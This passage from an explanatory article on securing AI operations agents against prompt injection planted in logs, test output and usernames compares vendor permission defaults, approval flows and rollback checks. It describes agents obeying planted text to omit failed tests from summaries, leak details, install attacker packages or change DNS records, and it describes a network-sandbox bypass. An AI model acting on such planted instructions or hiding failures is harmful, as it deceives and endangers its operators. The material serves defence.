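Suppose the web shop's agent reads the planted username and decides to roll back the database, but its account can only read. The database server refuses the command because it checks the account's permissions, and the attacker's text doesn't affect that check. *LogJack* points out that an attacker can't use a read-only agent to gain permissions or run code, whatever text the agent reads.

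In an August 2026 post, Microsoft recommends assuming that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because of "a poisoned log line" or through its own mistake. Microsoft also warns against relying on controls that the agent can inspect or influence. For example, a list of approved commands is little use if the agent can edit the file that contains it, because an attacker can use planted text to tell the agent to change the list first.

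*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested such restrictions on a demonstration shop. Cypress is a program that opens a website's pages and checks what they display. Here it checked that the shop cut a customer's delivery note to 40 characters. The check failed on a 407-character note, and Cypress quoted the whole note in its error message. The note contained instructions for the AI assistant to leave the failure out of its summary, send the details to an outside address and call a shell tool.

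Three open models each triaged the failures 165 times. One acted on the note in 156 triages (95%), and the other two did so in 12 and 9. The agent's restrictions stopped every attempt. It had no credentials for Cypress, Slack or the servers, and could only read the test run through one service and post a single summary through another.

Those 177 attempts are weaker evidence than 177 different attacks would be. They all came from one note, which didn't change in response to failures, so they tested the same few restrictions repeatedly. Mikhalev designed both the attack and the restrictions, and the shop has no real customers. But in this test, the same restrictions worked for a model that nearly always obeyed the note and for two that rarely did.

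Despite the restrictions, the two more resistant models copied the note into nearly every summary. Mikhalev lists five kinds of harm such an agent could do, only two of which need network access. One of the other three is leaving a failed test out of the morning summary, which makes a blocked release look ready. An ordinary program could prevent that by listing the failed tests itself and leaving only the commentary to the model.

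### What each limit stops

The table applies six limits to three harmful fixes from the attacks described earlier.

| Limit | Package from an attacker's source | DNS change through Cloudflare | Downgrade to a version with a security hole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only access | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| List of permitted actions | Stops it if the list excludes new software | Stops it if the list excludes DNS | Allows it if the list includes rollbacks |
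| Separate credentials for proposing and executing | Depends on the approver | Depends on the approver | Depends on the approver |
| Blocked outbound connections | Stops the download | Allows it | Usually allows it |
| Command checks | Stop it if a rule covers package sources | Stop it if a rule covers DNS | Stop it only if they know which versions are unsafe |
| Automatic rollback | Comes too late, because the code has run | Restores the record but not the diverted email | Leaves it in place if the site looks healthy |

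*Read-only access* stops all three, but the agent can still leak what it reads. If it can open web pages, it can put a password in the address of a page on the attacker's server. It can also send a false diagnosis to an engineer, who then makes the harmful change. Read-only access can also be broad. According to AWS's *What's new*, since August 5, 2026, customers have been able to let the agent do everything AWS's general read-only policy allows, and also decrypt data.

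*A list of permitted actions* works best when nobody can override it during an incident. According to Takayama, AWS's agent refuses some operations even after a person approves them, including deletions and changes to the permission boundaries that constrain the agent. It also refuses to start a service with a role attached, because that service could then take actions that the agent can't.

With *separate credentials*, an agent proposes a change and another system carries it out. Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions* describes an agent with no direct write access to the customer's monitoring platforms. AWS instead issues temporary credentials for each approved operation. They permit only that operation on the approved resource, and only if the customer's role already allows it. An engineer who approves a new network route therefore can't accidentally authorise a password change. But these credentials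 offer no protection if the engineer approves the operation the attacker wanted.

The separation also fails if the system that executes the change is another agent that treats the proposal as instructions. In an AWS walkthrough, the operations agent's plan becomes the prompt for Kiro, a coding agent that runs unattended and is allowed to write files and use a shell. A developer reviews Kiro's code before deployment, but by then Kiro may already have run commands. Text planted in a log could reach that shell if the plan included it.

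Tenet's first recommendation is to block outbound connections. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet says this alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak. That is plausible for the Sentry and Datadog attacks, but the Sentry package came from the public npm registry, which many developers would want to exempt from the block. They would instead need a private copy that holds only packages the company has checked. Blocking doesn't help with the Cloudflare attack, because the agent changed the DNS records through a connection it needed for its normal work.

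A network sandbox can also have flaws. SC Media reports that Tenet found a way to leak data from Claude Desktop with its network sandbox on. A malicious document contained an access token from the attacker's own, more permissive environment, and the gateway that controls outgoing traffic accepted it. Anthropic fixed this before Tenet presented the attack.

*Command checks* inspect each action just before it runs. *LogJack* suggests allowing reads automatically, sending writes to a person, and blocking shell commands and permission changes. The paper predicts that this would prevent most of its attacks, but it didn't test it as a defence. Its own program for spotting dangerous commands looked for text patterns, a method the paper calls brittle.

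Microsoft lets customers write such checks, called hooks. *Agent hooks* gives an example that blocks commands matching a pattern, and customers choose whether the agent may proceed if the check crashes. According to *Tool access policies*, a hook can also be a language model, and an "allow" from it overrides even a ban that applies to the whole agent. Planted text that misled the model could therefore let the agent take a banned action. Only administrators can create hooks, and Microsoft logs every override, but it would be safer to use a language model only to block actions.

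### Tenet's tool

Tenet has released a free tool, agent-jackstop, for Cursor and Claude Code. According to SC Media, the tool blocks outbound connections by default, requires a person to approve every command, stops programs that the agent starts from reading credentials, and tells the agent to distrust what its tools return. The last measure is probably the weakest, because similar warnings failed in Tenet's own tests. SC Media does not report how many attacks the tool stops.

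Tenet also advises companies to review every tool an agent connects to, and never to let data an agent reads become an instruction it runs. An operations agent can't follow the second rule literally, since it bases every fix on data. A workable version would let the data influence the agent's choice among known actions, but not supply a command, a package name or a web address.

Tenet says that sandboxes and better prompts aren't enough, and that companies need software that watches the agent and stops it before it acts. Tenet has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the Cloudflare attack supports part of it, because only a control that looked at the DNS change itself could have caught the attack.

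### When undoing a change helps

Stratus, the operations agent in SREGym, reverses a failed fix before trying another, which keeps failed attempts from accumulating on a live system. Without added noise, Stratus fixed slightly more faults than Claude Code did on the same model, but Clark and colleagues compared whole agents, so their results don't show how much the undo mechanism contributed. Their comparison also didn't include an attacker.

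An attacker who causes the errors can decide when they stop. Suppose the web shop's agent installs an older, vulnerable version, and the attacker stops sending bad requests ten minutes later. The error rate returns to normal, so an automatic check passes and the vulnerable version stays running. The attacker could also keep the errors going after a real repair until the system reversed it.

Commercial agents make similar checks. AWS says its agent confirms after each action that the issue is resolved. Datadog's *Bits Remediation* describes a button that does the same, and recommends waiting for the alert to recover if errors from before the fix are still in the measurement window. These checks help catch ordinary mistakes, but a falling error rate doesn't show that a change was safe.

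### Four actions compared

How much approval an action needs depends on the worst damage it could do and how much of that damage could be undone. The rules below are one possible policy for the web shop, assuming that strangers wrote some of the agent's evidence.

| Action | Possible harm | Reversibility | Evidence required | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart one service | A short outage and the loss of whatever was in memory | The service comes back by itself, but the lost data doesn't | A failed health check or a memory reading from the machine | Nobody for the first restart in an hour, then the on-call engineer |
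| Roll back a release | An old security hole reopens, or the older version can't read newer data | Usually easy, unless the data format changed or someone used the hole | A deployment record that fits the timing, a successful trial on one machine, and no known hole in the older version | The on-call engineer, plus the security team if the release fixed a hole |
| Add a package source | The attacker's code runs with the machine's full privileges | Removing the source is easy, but stolen passwords stay stolen | The source is already on the company's approved list | The security team, through the normal process for new software |
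| Change a DNS record | Web traffic and email go to the attacker | Restoring the record is easy, but old copies can persist for hours and diverted email is gone | The new value matches the company's own configuration records | The domain's owner and a second person |

The hourly limit on restarts is meant to stop an outsider who can trigger an alert from making the agent restart the service repeatedly. Bilal and colleagues propose a budget of this kind for each level of autonomy.

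Reversibility alone is a poor guide to risk. Resolve AI rates silencing an alert as low risk because someone can cancel the silence at any time. That is reasonable for a noisy alert, but an intruder may need only an hour without alarms.

### What the vendors allow by default

The AWS and Datadog rules below come from documentation current in late 2026. Microsoft's date mainly from spring 2026 and may have changed since.

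| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent | Datadog Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can it change infrastructure by default? | No | No | No, an administrator must first permit the action |
| Who approves once it can? | An operator, for every change | An administrator in Review mode, nobody in Autonomous mode | A user with one click, or nobody in the autonomous preview |
| What does it always refuse? | Deletions, changes to its own boundaries, and passing on roles | Deletions and changes to resources under a read-only lock | Any action on a resource that no guardrail covers |

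All three are cautious by default, but the permissions can become broad once a customer lets the agent make changes. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* is a ready-made set of permissions for changes that an operator has approved. According to Takayama, it covers everything except nine services for managing accounts, identities and credentials. The temporary credentials narrow these permissions for each operation, and a customer can write a stricter policy. For investigations, AWS advises customers to grant only the read permissions the agent needs.

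Azure SRE Agent begins with read access, but if it lacks a permission for an operation, it can ask an administrator to let it use theirs. Microsoft says the agent doesn't keep the permission afterwards. A false diagnosis could still lead to a change if it persuades an administrator to authorise one. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only administrators can give approval in Review mode. They may be better placed to judge a proposal, but their permissions are also the most dangerous to lend.

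According to Microsoft, incident responses default to Review mode and scheduled tasks to Autonomous mode. A global setting, which also defaults to Review, limits how autonomously both can run. An administrator who raises that limit to automate one trusted response might therefore also let scheduled tasks act on their own. According to Microsoft's June documentation, actions other than changes to Azure infrastructure follow the customer's response plan, which may let them proceed without approval.

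Microsoft's *Network integration* lists unrestricted outbound access as the default and recommends a controlled virtual network for production. A customer who keeps the default lacks the protection that Tenet puts first.

Datadog requires a *guardrail*, a rule that names the actions Bits may take and the resources it may change. In Datadog's example, a team lets Bits adjust memory limits on its own in a test environment but requires approval elsewhere. A guardrail can send Slack notifications for autonomous actions. Datadog also records every action with the investigation that led to it, which helps engineers trace a bad change afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

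### Approvers make mistakes too

Nobody appears to have measured how often engineers approve harmful fixes from operations agents, but that rate matters as much as how often the agents propose them. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers approve one in five. If the agent proposes the attacker's fix in 90% of attacks, as in the trials by Pasquini and colleagues, 18% of attacks succeed. An attacker who made five independent attempts would then have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts may not be independent, because a second strange proposal might make the approver suspicious.

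Reviewers can be expected to make mistakes. A false diagnosis looks like routine repair advice, and agents often add true details that make it more convincing. Reviewers also get used to approving requests because most are genuine. If an engineer receives 200 requests a month and one is malicious, approving all of them unread is right 99.5% of the time. The surveys on alert fatigue suggest that attention can decline under those conditions, although dismissing an alert is a different decision from approving a change.

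Microsoft recommends watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and automating the kinds that the team consistently approves. This is a sensible way to find out which fixes work in ordinary incidents, but it provides little evidence about attacks. There may be no attacks in those few weeks, and an attacker would want to imitate the kind of request that people always approve.

A demonstration on Microsoft's community site shows how a dangerous change can look routine. A web application had lost contact with its database because someone had turned off the database's public access. The agent correctly diagnosed the problem and restored the connection by turning public access back on and adding a firewall rule, with "just approval clicks" from the human. But in a real company, someone may have turned off public access to protect the data, and an approver who saw only that the fix would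 end the outage might not realize this.

A company could measure its own failure rate by mixing test proposals into the real ones, much as many companies send staff fake phishing emails. The system would have to block the test changes even if someone approved them.

### What an approval screen should show

One of Microsoft's sample requests includes a warning that the proposed restart may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and AWS includes the steps for undoing a change. These details help the engineer understand the consequences of approval, but neither vendor mentions showing who could have written the evidence.

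For the attack on SocialNet, where the agent recommended an upgrade from the attacker's package source, a better screen would include:

- the full address of the package source, with a note that the company has never used it
- the original log entry, with the visitor's text marked, so that the engineer can see that the address came from a username
- the checks the agent made against sources that visitors can't write to, or a statement that it made none
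- the damage that removing the package source later wouldn't repair

An ordinary program should fill in these items wherever possible, because an agent that believes the false diagnosis will probably describe the evidence as sound. The screen should show the visitor's text as plain text, without links or formatting, since an attacker may try to persuade the engineer too.

A second approver, like a second model, adds little unless they look at something the first one didn't.

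### Recovery time

The main argument for autonomy is faster recovery. AWS describes an incident that its agent diagnosed in four minutes without human help. Microsoft describes one in which the investigation takes five minutes and an engineer then spends ten more making the fix by hand. These are the vendors' own examples, and much of the time saved doesn't require autonomy. An agent that prepares the change and waits for an engineer to approve it with one click saves most of those ten minutes if the engineer is already at the keyboard, though autonomy matters more at night, when the engineer has to wake up first.

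Microsoft argues that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still running the system "one click at a time". It accepts human review for irreversible changes with serious consequences, but wants to make many more actions safe enough to automate. With fewer approval requests, people could also give more attention to the dangerous ones.

Suppose waiting for approval takes ten minutes. Letting an agent act without approval would save 1,000 minutes over 100 restarts. If 20 of those restarts were unnecessary and each caused a minute of downtime, the total would be 20 minutes of unnecessary downtime, so automating restarts is clearly worthwhile. Automating 100 DNS changes would save the same 1,000 minutes, but a single day-long hijack would cause 1,440 minutes of disruption, not counting any stolen email or passwords.
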